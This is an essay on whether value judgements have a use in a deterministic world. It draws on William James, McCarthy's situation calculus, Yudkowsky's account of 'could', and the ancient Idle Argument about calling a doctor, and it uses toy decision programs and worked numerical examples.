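# Value judgements in deterministic agents, and uncertainty about one's own decisions

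## What is the dispute about value judgements in a deterministic world?

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. If determinism is true, what a person will do next Tuesday was already fixed a century before her birth. Philosophers have long argued about what this would mean for free will and blame. A narrower dispute concerns value judgements, which are judgements that something is good or bad, is better or worse than something else, or ought to happen, such as "The early train is better than the late one."

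Some people hold that value judgements serve no purpose in a deterministic world. Others answer that anything that chooses by comparing actions has to make value judgements, and that a deterministic agent can choose this way. Both sides are arguing about what would follow if the world were deterministic, so nobody needs to know whether it is in order to take a side. Their arguments come from the literature on free will, from decision theory (the study of how to choose well), and from agent foundations, a newer field that tries to describe mathematically what a reasoning and choosing system is.

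### Only one future

The argument that value judgements are idle begins with the premise that if determinism is true, only one future can happen. Someone who calls a different future better is comparing the real one with something that was never going to occur. The comparison doesn't change the real future, and was itself determined from the beginning of time. On this argument, telling someone that she should take the early train, when she is going to take a later one, is recommending something that cannot happen.

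In a philosophy forum post, *Objective truth in a determined universe?*, MondoR (2021) argued bluntly that if everything is as it had to be, including what each observer reports, then the efforts of scientists and philosophers are no more worthwhile than those of anyone who disagrees with them. As stated, this does not follow. Two thermometers can both be deterministic while one is ten degrees off, and the fact that physics fixed both readings is no reason to consider them equally accurate. MondoR also makes the kind of judgement in question, since calling efforts "no more worthwhile" is a judgement about their worth.

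A more serious ground for the idleness claim concerns possibility. In his 1884 lecture *The Dilemma Of Determinism*, the American philosopher and psychologist William James used the example of choosing whether to walk home afterwards by Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street. An indeterminist holds that both walks are really possible until he sets out on one, while a determinist holds that one of them was always impossible, however open it looked. On the determinist's view, alternatives that never come about are "pure illusions", so a judgement that the other street would have been better is about an illusion.

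James had little patience with "soft determinism", the position of writers who accepted determinism but kept the word "freedom" (philosophers now call a closely related view compatibilism). He thought they had obscured a question of fact with a question about words. He connected determinism to value through what he called judgments of regret, which people make constantly when they wish that something might be otherwise. If nothing could have been otherwise, it is hard to see what the wish is about.

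### A machine that has to evaluate

The reply starts with a fully deterministic agent, built so that it cannot act until it has run a procedure that assigns a value to each of several actions. A minimal example is a program that values actions A, B and C at 4, 7 and 5 and outputs the one with the highest value. It would be odd to say that this machine has no use for evaluation, since it could not choose an action without the evaluating procedure.

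Defenders of the reply add that an agent has no reason to resign itself to whatever will happen, because its own decision helps determine what happens. Such resignation assumes fatalism, the view that an outcome will come about whatever one decides, and determinism does not entail fatalism. The agent also does not normally know what it will decide until it has finished deciding, so it is uncertain about something that the state of the world has already fixed.

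Several terms in this reply need defining, and the example of James at the door of the lecture hall can illustrate most of them.

An *agent* is anything that acts, and the agents at issue here choose what to do by working through alternatives. James is an agent of this kind, and so is a chess program that examines several moves before playing one. A planet is not, since nothing in it computes what other orbits would lead to. An *option* is an action that the agent treats as one it would perform if it decided to. Taking Oxford Street is an option for James, but flying home over the rooftops is not. This definition leaves open whether physics permits him to take Oxford Street this evening, and much of the dispute depends on that omission.

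A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. *Should you go with your best guess?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines credences as the weights people give to possibilities according to how plausible they find them. The post also argues that rational degrees of belief are often indeterminate, so the single number is an idealisation. James might have a credence of 0.8 that Divinity Avenue is clear of snow. The street is either clear or it isn't, and the 0.8 describes only his information about it. This kind of uncertainty, called *subjective uncertainty*, can exist to any degree in a fully deterministic world.

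*Foreknowledge* means that somebody knows a future event beforehand, as an astronomer knows the date of the next eclipse, or as the aliens in the film *Arrival* know their future. People readily infer foreknowledge from determinism. The French mathematician Laplace did so when he wrote that an intelligence that knew the position and momentum of every particle could predict the whole history of a deterministic universe. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, challenges this inference with a device designed to do the opposite of whatever prediction it receives. The definitions here require only that a future can be fixed without being known, just as the music box can play only one tune even if the child listening has never heard it.

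### Value, reward and utility

A *value function* is a procedure that takes a situation, or a situation and an action, and returns an estimate of how good the results would be. A driver who looks at two toll booth queues and estimates a wait of five minutes in one and eight in the other is using a crude value function. Two related concepts are easy to confuse with it.

One is *reward*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving numerical feedback. Reward is the number the program receives at each moment, and value is an estimate of the total reward it will receive from some point onward. Suppose Oxford Street takes James past a bakery (+2), then along a dark and icy stretch (−3), then to his own door (+5). Divinity Avenue takes him along a dull block (0), then a pleasant one (+2), then to the same door (+5).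 At the corner, Oxford Street offers the higher next reward (2 versus 0), but Divinity Avenue has the higher value (7 versus 4). If James chose by the next reward alone, he would take Oxford Street and receive less in total.

When the results are uncertain, James weights each possible total by his credence in it. If he has a credence of 0.8 that Divinity Avenue is clear, and snow would cut the walk's total from 7 to 2, then the walk's value is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6. Researchers in reinforcement learning write such a value as Q(s, a), the expected sum of the rewards that follow from taking action a in situation s, often with later rewards discounted. James can calculate the values of both walks, 4 and 6, before he takes a step. This matters to the reply because one of the two walks will never happen.

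The other related concept is a *utility function*, which ranks whole outcomes, or whole worlds, without regard to which action would bring them about. James may prefer getting home dry at six to getting home wet at half past five. To choose a street, he also needs beliefs about where the streets lead and about the weather. *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect*, an essay on the parts of goal-pursuing systems, describes an agent that uses a model of the world to work back from the best-ranked world to the behaviour that would produce it. A value function for actions already incorporates such beliefs, so an agent can use it directly to choose an action.

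Writers on artificial systems use "values" more loosely than this. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, takes the "values" of such systems to be their objective functions, the quantities that their designers set them to maximise or minimise. An objective function may be used only during training and not when the finished system acts. The reply instead needs a procedure that the agent runs at the moment of choice and whose output determines what it does.

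### The reply in steps

With the terms in place, the argument goes like this.

1. An agent that chooses by comparison needs values for several actions, including actions that it will not perform.
2. While it is comparing them, it must treat each of these actions as something it may yet do.
3. An agent can have several values to compare, and can treat several actions as open, in a world where only one future is possible.
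4. So value judgements have a use in a deterministic world.

The conclusion of the four steps is only that value judgements are not idle, which is a weaker claim than compatibilists usually make. The steps do not establish that the agent is free or that it deserves praise for choosing well. A person could accept all four and still think that determinism makes punishment indefensible.

The list also relies on an unstated premise, that the numbers a value function returns are value judgements, or close enough to them for the conclusion to follow. Without this premise, the machine shows only that numbers can be useful to a deterministic system.

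### Where people disagree

Hardly anyone would deny that a comparison needs at least two things to compare. The dispute over the opening step is about how much of deciding involves comparison. A person who brushes her teeth every night at eleven is following a policy, a rule that maps a situation to an action, and she may not evaluate anything before she does it. If most behaviour is like that, the reply is sound but applies to few cases.

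A contributor to the forum thread *What is the subjective experience of free will for agents?* raises a more radical doubt, arguing that there are no objective decisions, only people's perception of them. The contributor holds that the brain's algorithm produces both the feeling of free will and theories of decision as by-products, and that the sensible course is to watch the world unfold and enjoy the illusion of choosing. This may be a fair account of the feeling, but it fits the evaluating machine badly. The values 4, 7 and 5 are not by-products of the program's choice, because its output depends on them. If the 7 were a 3, the program would output C.

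The requirement that an agent treat every option as something it might do is probably the most contested part. On a weak reading, the agent must not rule out an action before evaluating it. On a stronger reading, the agent must not know, or even have a firm opinion about, which action it will take. Philosophers in the Kantian tradition have assigned prediction and decision to two separate standpoints, so that a person who forecasts her own choice has for that moment stopped making it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues against this view, starting from what it calls the happy cases, in which a person predicts that she will do what she has strong reason to do. Someone who is sure that she will take the early train, because it is plainly the better one, does not seem to have suspended her agency. If that is right, the strong reading is false, and the reply should not depend on it.

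Another claim is that none of this requires an undetermined world. James conceded more to this claim than one might expect. He imagined that the powers governing the universe erased the ten minutes of his walk and put him back at the door, with everything else the same, and that he then took the other street. He argued that an onlooker shown both universes could not tell which was the impossible one, and concluded that a world of chance and a world of necessity would be outwardly identical. If so, weighing which street to take would also look the same in both worlds, and a defender of the claim can take that as support.

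But James also held that the quarrel over determinism is "altogether metaphysical" and has nothing to do with psychological detail. In his view, even an accurate description of how an agent compares its options does not answer the complaint that only one of those options was ever possible. The two sides can agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about whether its evaluating "makes a difference". The defender says it does, because a different evaluation would have led to a different action. James's side holds that evaluating makes a real difference only if the other action could actually have happened.

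Someone who grants the rest of the argument can still attack the conclusion by questioning the unstated premise. *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, a forum essay, responds to a writer who said that claims about what ought to be are either about the world that is or about the world that is not, and that the second sort did not interest him. The essay replies that anyone with options is interested in what to do with them, and so in what he ought to do. That helps the defender of value language, but the essay also argues that statements about what should be done do not reduce by definition to statements about the physical world. "The function returned 7 for B" is a statement about the physical world, and it is a further question whether returning 7 amounts to judging that B is the better action or only does the job that such a judgement does in a person.

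*Good and Real* (Drescher, 2006) defends a deterministic universe and offers a computational account of the good. The physicist David Deutsch, a sympathetic reader, called its debunking of errors clear and compelling in a comment printed with the book, but said its solution to the nature of right and wrong had not convinced him. Regret is an even harder case for the reply, because it comes after the choice. James's judgement at the door that Divinity Avenue is the better street influences which street he takes, but his judgement the next morning that he took the wrong one comes too late to affect the walk.

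## How can a deterministic program weigh actions it will never take?

The three-action program has a list of actions, a value function, and a loop that goes through the list. The loop runs the value function on each action and compares the result with the highest value so far. If the new value is higher, the program stores that action and its value in place of the old ones. At the end of the list, it outputs the stored action.

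| Step | What the program does | Number returned | Stored action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluates A | 4 | A (4) |
| 2 | Evaluates B | 7 | B (7) |
| 3 | Evaluates C | 5 | B (7) |
| 4 | Outputs the stored action | none | B |

The program outputs B every time it runs on this input, so if the powers in James's story rewound the universe to the moment before step 1 and let it run again unchanged, the program would output B again. A and C were therefore never possible outputs in the sense of "possible" that James cared about.

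The program still evaluated the actions it didn't take. In step 3, its circuits processed a description of C and stored the number 5 in memory. That step took place, just as the output did, even though C never did. Evaluating an action and performing it are different events, so a world with only one possible future can contain three evaluations followed by one action.

### What the losing values contribute

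Suppose an engineer now edits the value function so that it returns 9 for C, and changes nothing else. The program again has B stored when it reaches step 3, but 9 is greater than 7, so C replaces B and becomes the output. The value of B is still 7, so B does not explain the different output. A common way to test whether one thing helps to cause another is to change it, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the result changes. By that test, the value of C helped to cause the original output, although the program never performed C.

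The output changes only if C's value passes 7, so raising it from 5 to 6 or lowering it to −100 makes no difference. The value of 5 still helped determine the output in the actual run, even though the program had B stored both before and after step 3. After step 2, B was only the better of the two actions compared so far. It became the output because C's value was then found to be lower.

A program that looked only at A and B to save effort would output B whether C was worth 5 or 9, and it would be wrong if C was worth 9. Any program that finds the best action whatever the values are must therefore get some information about every action on its list, though that information can be rough. If the programmer knows that no action ever scores above 7, the program can safely stop after step 2, but this still relies on information about the value of C, an action the program won't take.

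The number 5 can also be wrong. If C would have led to results worth 9, the program has made a mistake, even though nobody will see those results. To avoid such mistakes, a program needs a way to work out what each action would lead to.

### A branching theory inside a deterministic one

The computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, worked on this problem for decades. His *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws* (1963) gave a formal theory of situations and the effects of actions, meant for the Advice Taker, a program that would decide what to do by reasoning. McCarthy and Hayes's *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969) developed this theory into the situation calculus, a logical language for describing what would follow from an action in a given situation. McCarthy's *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005)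 used this language to describe a choice in a deterministic world.

The basic expression is

`s′ = Result(e, s)`

which means that s′ is the situation that results if event e occurs in situation s. With James at the door of the lecture hall, one such equation gives the situation that results if he takes Oxford Street, and another gives the situation that results if he takes Divinity Avenue. Both equations can be true together, because neither of them settles which street he takes. McCarthy called a theory of this sort non-deterministic, with branching time. The word is a little misleading, since the theory has nothing to do with chance. It leaves the next event open in the way that a road map shows both turnings at a junction without showing which one a driver will take, and the map can be perfectly accurate even if physics has already settled the driver's route.

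To describe what does happen, McCarthy added a second expression, Occurs(e, s), which asserts that event e occurs in situation s. If e occurs in s, then the next situation is Result(e, s):

`Occurs(e, s) → Next(s) = Result(e, s)`

Each statement about what occurs removes some branches. If every situation has such a statement, only a single line of situations remains, and the theory becomes deterministic.

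For an agent with two available actions, a1 and a2, McCarthy supplied the missing statement with a rule of choice:

`Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)`

`Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2`

The agent does whatever Choose returns. Choose returns a1 if the agent prefers the situation that a1 would lead to, and a2 otherwise. An agent that is indifferent between the two situations does a2, so the rule always yields exactly one action.

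Once the rule is added, the whole theory determines what the agent does. But the rule uses Result twice, once for each action, so it still relies on the branching theory. As McCarthy put it, the agent "uses a non-determinist theory as a computational device". He called this ability simple deterministic free will, and offered "imitation free will" for readers whose philosophy ruled out the first name. A determinist who refuses to call it free will can still accept this account of how the agent chooses.

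### Greedy John

McCarthy's worked example is a man called greedy John, who is in situation S0 and can do A1 or A2. The premises are these:

- Result(A1, S0) = S1, and Result(A2, S0) = S2.
- In S1 John has $2 million, and in S2 he has $1 million.
- Whenever John has more wealth in one situation than in another, he prefers the situation in which he has more.

John prefers S1 to S2 because 2 million is more than 1 million. Choose therefore returns A1, so John does A1 in S0. The situation after S0 is S1, and S2 never occurs.

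The $1 million that John would have had in S2 is still one of the premises. Without it, nothing establishes that S1 leaves him richer than the alternative would. A figure from a situation that never exists is therefore one of the reasons for the conclusion, much as the engineer found, by editing the value of C, that the value of an unperformed action is one of the causes of the program's output.

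McCarthy left some premises out to keep the example short. The derivation also needs a statement that A1 and A2 are the only actions available, and it needs nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions. For example, if John turned out to have a third action that would bring him $3 million, the conclusion that he does A1 would no longer hold.

John compares situations, whereas the three-action program assigns numbers to actions. McCarthy considered a more general rule in which an agent prefers one action to another directly, but he was doubtful about it because he couldn't see how to represent ordinary preferences between actions except as preferences between the situations they lead to. On that view, the numbers 4, 7 and 5 summarize how good the three resulting situations would be. He also thought that adding more actions or making the results probabilistic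 wouldn't change the nature of the choice.

### What sort of thing is S2?

A determinist could object that if the past and the laws of nature guarantee that John does A1, then no complete state of the world has that past, obeys those laws, and also has John doing A2. S2 therefore seems to be a contradiction, and John seems to have been comparing a real prospect with an impossible one.

McCarthy answers that the results an agent computes are approximate situations, "not full states of the world". They contain only the features that the agent's theory covers. John's S2 includes his having a million dollars, but nothing about the air molecules in the room or whatever would have had to be different in his brain for him to do A2. Because S2 leaves so much out, it would conflict with the laws of nature only if someone filled in the rest of the world, including everything that leads John to do A1.

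When a chess program considers sacrificing its queen, for example, it computes which pieces would then stand on which squares. That position is legal whether or not the program ever plays the move, and the program doesn't need to describe a world in which its own processor ran differently.

This seems to me the most useful idea in McCarthy's paper, though he left it unfinished. He thought that part of the problem of building human-level artificial intelligence was to invent the right kind of entity for Result(a, s) to be. In an earlier letter on free will, McCarthy (1984) had already described all common-sense psychology as made of approximate theories, whose concepts stop working when examined too closely. An approximation also has to leave out the right things. John can easily leave the workings of his own brain out of S2, but an agent whose model of the world includes its own source code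 may not be able to leave itself out so cleanly.

### Telling whether something weighs alternatives

The theory sets a fairly strict test for whether a system weighs alternatives. Chess programs pass, but McCarthy thought that most other programs and nearly all animal behaviour fail. An animal that blinks by reflex protects its eyes without comparing anything. An animal that weighed what it would gain by pushing through a bush against the risk of a twig in the eye would be making a choice in McCarthy's sense. Behaviour alone cannot always show whether a system passes, since a program that looks up its moves in a table can play just like one that compares possible moves.

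McCarthy proposed an experiment in which an ape moves a lever left or right to push a prize off a shelf. The prize then bounces off six baffles towards either that ape or a rival. The experimenter sets the baffles at random before each trial, in full view of the ape. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 arrangements. If the ape trained on 32 of them and then succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy thought it would be reasonable to conclude that the ape could predict the bounces.

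That result would rule out simple memorising, but the ape might still have learned some short rule about the baffles without imagining where the prize would go. McCarthy's suggested experiment with frogs would test for comparison more directly. Suppose that a particular area of a frog's brain responds to the taste of a fly. If a frog that saw two flies showed a weak version of this response first to one and then to the other, and consistently chose between them according to taste, McCarthy would have given up his belief that frogs don't compare. This would be evidence of the evaluations themselves, including the evaluation of the fly that the frog didn't catch. McCarthy proposed both as thought experiments, but he hoped that somebody would try the one with apes.

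### "Could" as a label in a search

An earlier paper by McCarthy (2000) opens with the line "I can, but I won't". A determinist seems to have trouble with this sentence, because if physics guarantees that a woman won't jump into the river, it is unclear in what sense she can.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, answered by describing how simple planning programs work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, began with a program that has a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions that lead from one state to another. One way for it to find a plan is to grow a collection of states outward from the start:

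1. Label the starting state "reachable".
2. Take a reachable state, work out which states the available actions would lead to from there, and label those states "reachable" too.
3. Repeat until the goal has the label, then output the chain of actions that led to it.

Someone who knows how to drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, can label Berkeley reachable from San Jose without driving to San Francisco. She may consider a route through San Francisco, find no good road from there to her destination, and never visit it.

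The program gives its basic actions the label without first checking whether it will perform them. If it labelled only the action it was going to take, it would have to identify that action before it started searching. Every other label depends on the labels for basic actions. For example, if a person can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, then she can break the window.

Yudkowsky hypothesizes that human brains instinctively run a version of this procedure, and that a person experiences the label her brain applies as a feeling that she can go somewhere whenever she wants. People who hear that the world is deterministic then take it to mean that all actions except one are impossible, which seems to contradict the feeling. On his account there is no contradiction, because the labels are part of the search, not the physics. He offered no experimental evidence that brains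 work this way. His argument rests on how well the procedure fits the feeling, so it is best taken as a plausible sketch.

As part of the hypothesis, Yudkowsky takes "I could jump off that cliff" to mean that the speaker would jump if she wanted to. This can be true even if it is physically impossible that she will jump, provided it is impossible because she will never choose to. Likewise, the three-action program could output C because it would do so if C had the highest value, even though it never will on the original input. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from the "could" in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which expresses a small probability rather than an ability to have one at will.

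A commenter who had taken a university course on free will pointed out that this is close to what philosophers call classical compatibilism. It also shares a familiar weakness of that view. A woman with a severe phobia of spiders would pick one up if she chose to, but she can't bring herself to choose it, and most people would say she is unable to pick it up. So "would if she chose" looks incomplete as an account of human ability. This matters less for the account of weighing, because she can still work out what would happen if she picked up the spider and compare that with leaving it alone.

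### What the program has not yet computed

To choose an action, an algorithm has to suppose in turn that its output is A, B or C, work out what would follow in each case, and rank the results. Yudkowsky argued that its actual output "cannot be known to the algorithm until it has finished running", and that a person likewise has to go through a state of not knowing what she will decide before she can decide.

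The trace supports part of this. After step 2 the program has B stored, which is what it will output, but it would also have B stored at this point if C were worth 9. Nothing it has computed so far distinguishes the two cases. The output is already determined, and the program just hasn't computed it yet. An engineer running a copy on a faster computer could know the output before the original finished.

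Blum and Blum (2022) base an account of free will on the fact that computation takes time. It applies to a robot in a deterministic world such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Even with an exact rule, the robot needs some number of steps to get from its options to a decision.

The trace is not enough to establish Yudkowsky's claim about people. The three-action program never has beliefs about its own output, so it trivially doesn't know its output in advance. A person can have such beliefs. She may know from long habit what she will order before she has compared the dishes on the menu, or a friend who knows her well may tell her. The fact that comparing takes time doesn't rule out her knowing the result in one of these ways before she finishes.

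He also argued that choosing needs a lawful world, since someone who decided at random could hardly be in control. If the program's last step rolled a die to pick A, B or C, changing C's value from 5 to 9 would have no effect on which action came out. The program would still evaluate the actions, but its evaluations would be as useless as critics of value judgements suppose. The values therefore need some dependable connection with the output, but choosing may not require complete determinism, since a small amount of randomness would do less damage.

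### Is the explanation circular?

Yudkowsky had set out to explain "could" without using "possible", "able" or any similar word. Joseph Knecht, the most persistent critic in the comments, argued that he had failed because "reachable" means "able to be reached", which already contains the idea of possibility. Renaming the label would not help, Knecht said, because the algorithm would still sort states into those that it is possible to get to and those that it is not, and only possibility distinguishes the two groups. If another search is supposed to explain that possibility, the explanation never ends. If the explanation ends in something built into people's brains, then that is what possibility really is, and the search has not explained it.

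Yudkowsky replied by replacing "reachable" with the nonsense word "fizzbin". The program labels every action fizzbin. Then it gives the same label to whatever reliably follows from a fizzbin state, keeping track of the actions along the way. If the goal gets the label, the program outputs the actions that led there. To work out the consequences, it sets one part of a causal model to a chosen value and calculates the resulting values of the other parts. No step requires the program to know what is possible, and deterministic transistors can carry out every step.

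Knecht answered that it was still possible to label some states fizzbin and impossible to label others that way. Nick Tarleton replied that there are just the states that get the label and the states that don't. I think a third commenter, Cyan, made the best point in *Possibility and Could-ness* and its discussion. People often label a state reachable when they physically cannot reach it, and this causes many accidents. A man who tries to jump a stream and falls in because he misjudged its width had labelled the far bank reachable. If the label can be wrong about what is physically possible, a brain doesn't need access to the facts about physical possibility to apply it.

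The procedure is therefore not circular, but Knecht is still right that something remains to be explained. The man's label was mistaken because he would not have reached the far bank if he had jumped. The procedure shows how a brain or a program can form beliefs like "if I did this, that would follow", but not what makes such a belief true in a world where he never jumps. Yudkowsky has in effect replaced the puzzle about "could" with one about "would, if". This is progress, because a causal model gives a definite way to calculate "would, if" statements, but philosophers who find counterfactuals mysterious will still find them so.

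The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different problem. If the possible actions are the ones that an algorithm searches through, then what is possible for someone depends on how efficient her algorithm is. A slow search that tries everything would give her more possibilities than a clever one that skips most of them. People also regard many things as possible that they would never consider, such as jumping off a cliff in a clown suit. Aaronson suggested basing the account on all the states that the agent can represent, rather than on the states that the search visits.

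The correction seems right, and one of Yudkowsky's own examples supports it. He described three boards, each missing a square, and asked which could be covered exactly with dominoes. Every domino covers one grey and one yellow square, so a board with unequal numbers of each colour can't be covered. Only one of the boards has equal numbers, so a person can reject the other two without trying any arrangements on them, though she still uses information about all three. Similarly, a program can dismiss many actions together without evaluating each one, provided it has some reason to think none of them would win.

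Knecht also objected to the "if" in "if I wanted". He argued that under determinism a person could no more have wanted something else than 1 could have equalled 2, and that in ordinary logic a conditional with an impossible first half is true whatever its second half is. Yudkowsky conceded more than he needed to in reply. The only difference he admitted was that people can see at once that 1 is not 2, but don't know which decision is the determined one until they have made it.

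The three-action program suggests that conditionals of this kind can be false. If they were all automatically true, "if C were worth 9, the program would output A" would be as true as "if C were worth 9, the program would output C". But an engineer can change C's value to 9 in a copy of the program, and the copy outputs C. The edited copy is an ordinary machine that obeys the same laws of physics as the original, whereas there is no comparable way to find out what would happen if 1 were equal to 2.

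Another commenter, poke, complained that the same argument would let anyone claim that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit "if it wanted to", which means only that Mars would be somewhere else if Mars were different. Planets and programs would indeed both behave differently if they were different, so that conditional alone cannot make something a chooser. But the program, unlike Mars, calculates what several actions would lead to, and the results affect which action it outputs.

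## If the outcome is already fixed, why deliberate?

The three-action program cannot wonder whether its evaluations are worth the trouble. A person can, and if she believes that the future is already fixed, she may decide not to bother. Greek philosophers called this reasoning the *argos logos*, the Idle Argument or Lazy Argument, because anyone who followed it consistently would never do anything. The Roman statesman Cicero, in *De Fato* (*On Fate*, written in 44 BC and translated by H. Rackham in 1942), applied it to a sick person wondering whether to call a doctor:

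1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover with or without a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will fail to recover with or without a doctor.
3. One of these two outcomes is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero noticed that the argument can be stated without the word "fate". If the sentence "You will recover" has been true from all eternity, then by the same reasoning you will recover whatever you do, and if it has always been false, you won't recover, whatever you do. This version doesn't assume determinism. Cicero himself thought that "Scipio will take Numantia" had been true for ages before the general Scipio took that city, though no eternal chain of causes made it true. So if the Idle Argument worked, doctors would be pointless even in an undetermined world, provided that some statements about the future were already true in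 it.

*On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) notes that this argument never attracted as much criticism as Richard Taylor's famous 1962 argument for fatalism, but has lasted far longer and still occupies capable philosophers.

### Sorting the patients by how things turned out

Suppose 90 per cent of people with a certain illness recover if they call a doctor, and 30 per cent recover if they don't. Two hundred people fall ill, and half of them call.

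| | Recovered | Did not recover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called a doctor | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Did not call | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Someone who uses the Idle Argument reads this table one column at a time. Among the 120 people who recovered, those who called the doctor did no better than those who didn't, since everyone in that column recovered. Calling also made no difference among the 80 who did not recover. The doctor looks useless in both columns, and would even if she cured every patient she saw. Only a comparison of the rows shows what she contributes. Of the 100 people who called her, 90 recovered, compared with 30 of the 100 who didn't.

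The argument can look even stronger if the doctor charges a fee. In this example, recovery is worth 100 to the patient and calling costs her 5.

| | If she recovers | If she does not recover |
|---|---|---|
| She calls | 95 | −5 |
| She does not call | 100 | 0 |

Not calling is worth 5 more in both columns. Decision theorists use the term *dominance reasoning* for choosing an action because it does better than another in every case. This reasoning is sound when the choice doesn't influence which case holds. If the patient's chance of recovery were the same p either way, calling would be worth 100p − 5 and not calling would be worth 100p, so she should keep her money. In this example, however, p is 0.9 if she calls and 0.3 if she doesn't, so calling is worth 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 and not calling is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30.

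A determinist can accept these percentages, because they don't require any chance in the world. Imagine 100 patients whose bodies all follow strict laws. Thirty have a mild form of the illness and will recover whatever anyone does. Ten have a form that no doctor can treat. The other 60 will recover if a doctor treats them and not otherwise. If all 100 call a doctor, 30 + 60 = 90 recover. If nobody calls, 30 recover.

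A patient who cannot tell which group she is in should have a credence of 0.6 that the doctor will make the difference. The expected benefit of calling is therefore 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55, which equals the gap between 85 and 30.

For 40 of these patients, the conclusion of the Idle Argument is true, and a doctor would be a waste of money. That may be part of the argument's appeal, because everyone knows of colds that get better by themselves and diseases that nobody can cure. But the outcome is already fixed for the other 60 patients too, so a patient can't work out which group she is in from the fact that her outcome is fixed, and she needs a diagnosis to find out.

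### A patient who recovers only if she calls

The example also works without percentages. Suppose one of the 60 patients knows that she will recover if and only if she calls the doctor. Suppose also that the past and the laws of nature guarantee that she will call, although she doesn't know this yet. Her recovery is then fixed too.

The first step of the argument is that she will recover with or without a doctor. This is correct in the weakest sense of "if" that logicians use, in which "if she does not call, she will recover" is automatically true because she does call. "If she does not call and the moon explodes, she will recover" is true for the same reason. So in this sense the first step has nothing to do with what doctors accomplish.

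Calling would be pointless only if she would still recover without calling. This counterfactual is a stronger statement, and the description of the case makes it false. The Idle Argument therefore has to rely on the weak sense of "with or without a doctor" for its first step and the strong sense for its conclusion.

This patient will recover if and only if she calls the doctor. She is therefore choosing between calling and recovering, which is worth 95 after the fee, and not calling and not recovering, which is worth 0. Dominance reasoning relies on comparing 95 with 100, but the 100 is the value of recovering without a doctor, which she can't bring about.

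The figure of 0 describes a future that will never happen, but she needs it for the same reason the three-action program needed the value of C. Neither Yudkowsky's account of "could" nor the reply to the Idle Argument explains what makes it true that she would not have recovered in that future. In practice, doctors judge what would happen without treatment by comparing treated patients with similar untreated ones.

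### Events that are fated together

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate, so he needed an answer to the Idle Argument. According to Cicero, he divided facts into simple and complex ones. His example of a simple fact was that Socrates will die on a given day, whatever he does. His example of a complex one was that Laius will have a son, Oedipus. This doesn't hold "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", because it is fated both that he will do so and that Oedipus will be born as a result. Similarly, if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle with or without an opponent. Chrysippus thought that recovery and the doctor were connected in this way, and that calling the doctor was "just as much fated as recovering". Rackham's translation calls such events "condestinate", and modern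 writers usually call them "co-fated".

The reply is right about the patient who recovers if and only if she calls a doctor, though its examples differ more than they seem to. Milo needs an opponent because of what "wrestle" means, but whether this patient needs a doctor is a medical question, since patients often recover without one. Showing that two events are both fated is also not enough to answer the Idle Argument. Suppose the patient is fated to recover and also to hum a tune while she waits. The humming does nothing to help her recover. The Idle Argument fails because her recovery *depends on* the call. Chrysippus's examples all involve some dependence of this sort, even though the word "co-fated" does not make it explicit.

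His category of simple facts is harder to defend. The date of Socrates's death depended on many things Socrates did, including, in Plato's account, refusing his friends' offer to arrange his escape from prison. A determinist can say that the date was fixed long beforehand, but not that it would have been the same whatever Socrates did, which would be fatalism about the date.

Carneades, who led the rival school, the Academy, in the following century, disliked this whole line of discussion and offered a different argument. He reasoned that if everything has antecedent causes, all events are closely connected and happen by necessity, so nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, so not everything happens by fate. Cicero thought that this argument could not be made more rigorous.

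The Idle Argument is about whether calling a doctor does any good, but Carneades's argument is about whether it is up to the patient to call. Stoic scholar Keith Seddon, quoted in Classical Wisdom's *Fate and Free Will*, makes a similar point against Chrysippus, arguing that if earlier circumstances caused the patient to call the doctor, it is hard to see how she exercised free will in calling. A determinist who wants to keep free will needs some answer to that. She doesn't need one to explain why the patient should call, because the medicine works whether or not the patient was free.

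The Stoics answered Seddon's sort of worry by saying that the same cause affects different agents differently. Chrysippus compared this to pushing a cylinder. The push starts the cylinder moving, but it rolls because of its shape, and the same push would only slide a brick. The three-action program and its edited copy respond differently to the same list of actions for a similar reason.

Some scholars think the Stoics still had a problem. Alexander of Aphrodisias, a follower of Aristotle who wrote around AD 200, attacked Stoic determinism with a long series of arguments. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) concedes to his modern critics that many of these fail, because Alexander wrongly assumed that Stoic determinism was incompatible with the Aristotelian ideas he used. But it argues that one version of the Lazy Argument succeeds.

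The Idle Argument extends naturally from calling the doctor to deliberating about the call, but the extension contains the same mistake. Someone might argue that if the patient is fated to call, she will call whether or not she thinks it over first. But if she calls because she compared 95 with 0, her call depends on the comparison just as her recovery depends on the call, and the state of the world fixed all three. Some people would have called anyway, out of habit or because a relative insisted, and for them deliberation was unnecessary. Determinism doesn't imply that everyone is in that group.

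### From "fixed" to "known"

Determinism still tempts people to resign themselves to whatever happens, even though the Idle Argument is a poor one. One reason may be that they move without noticing from thinking that the future is fixed to thinking that someone could know it. If the future were known, a person would seem to have nothing left to do, but a fixed future that nobody knows leaves her deliberation more or less as it was.

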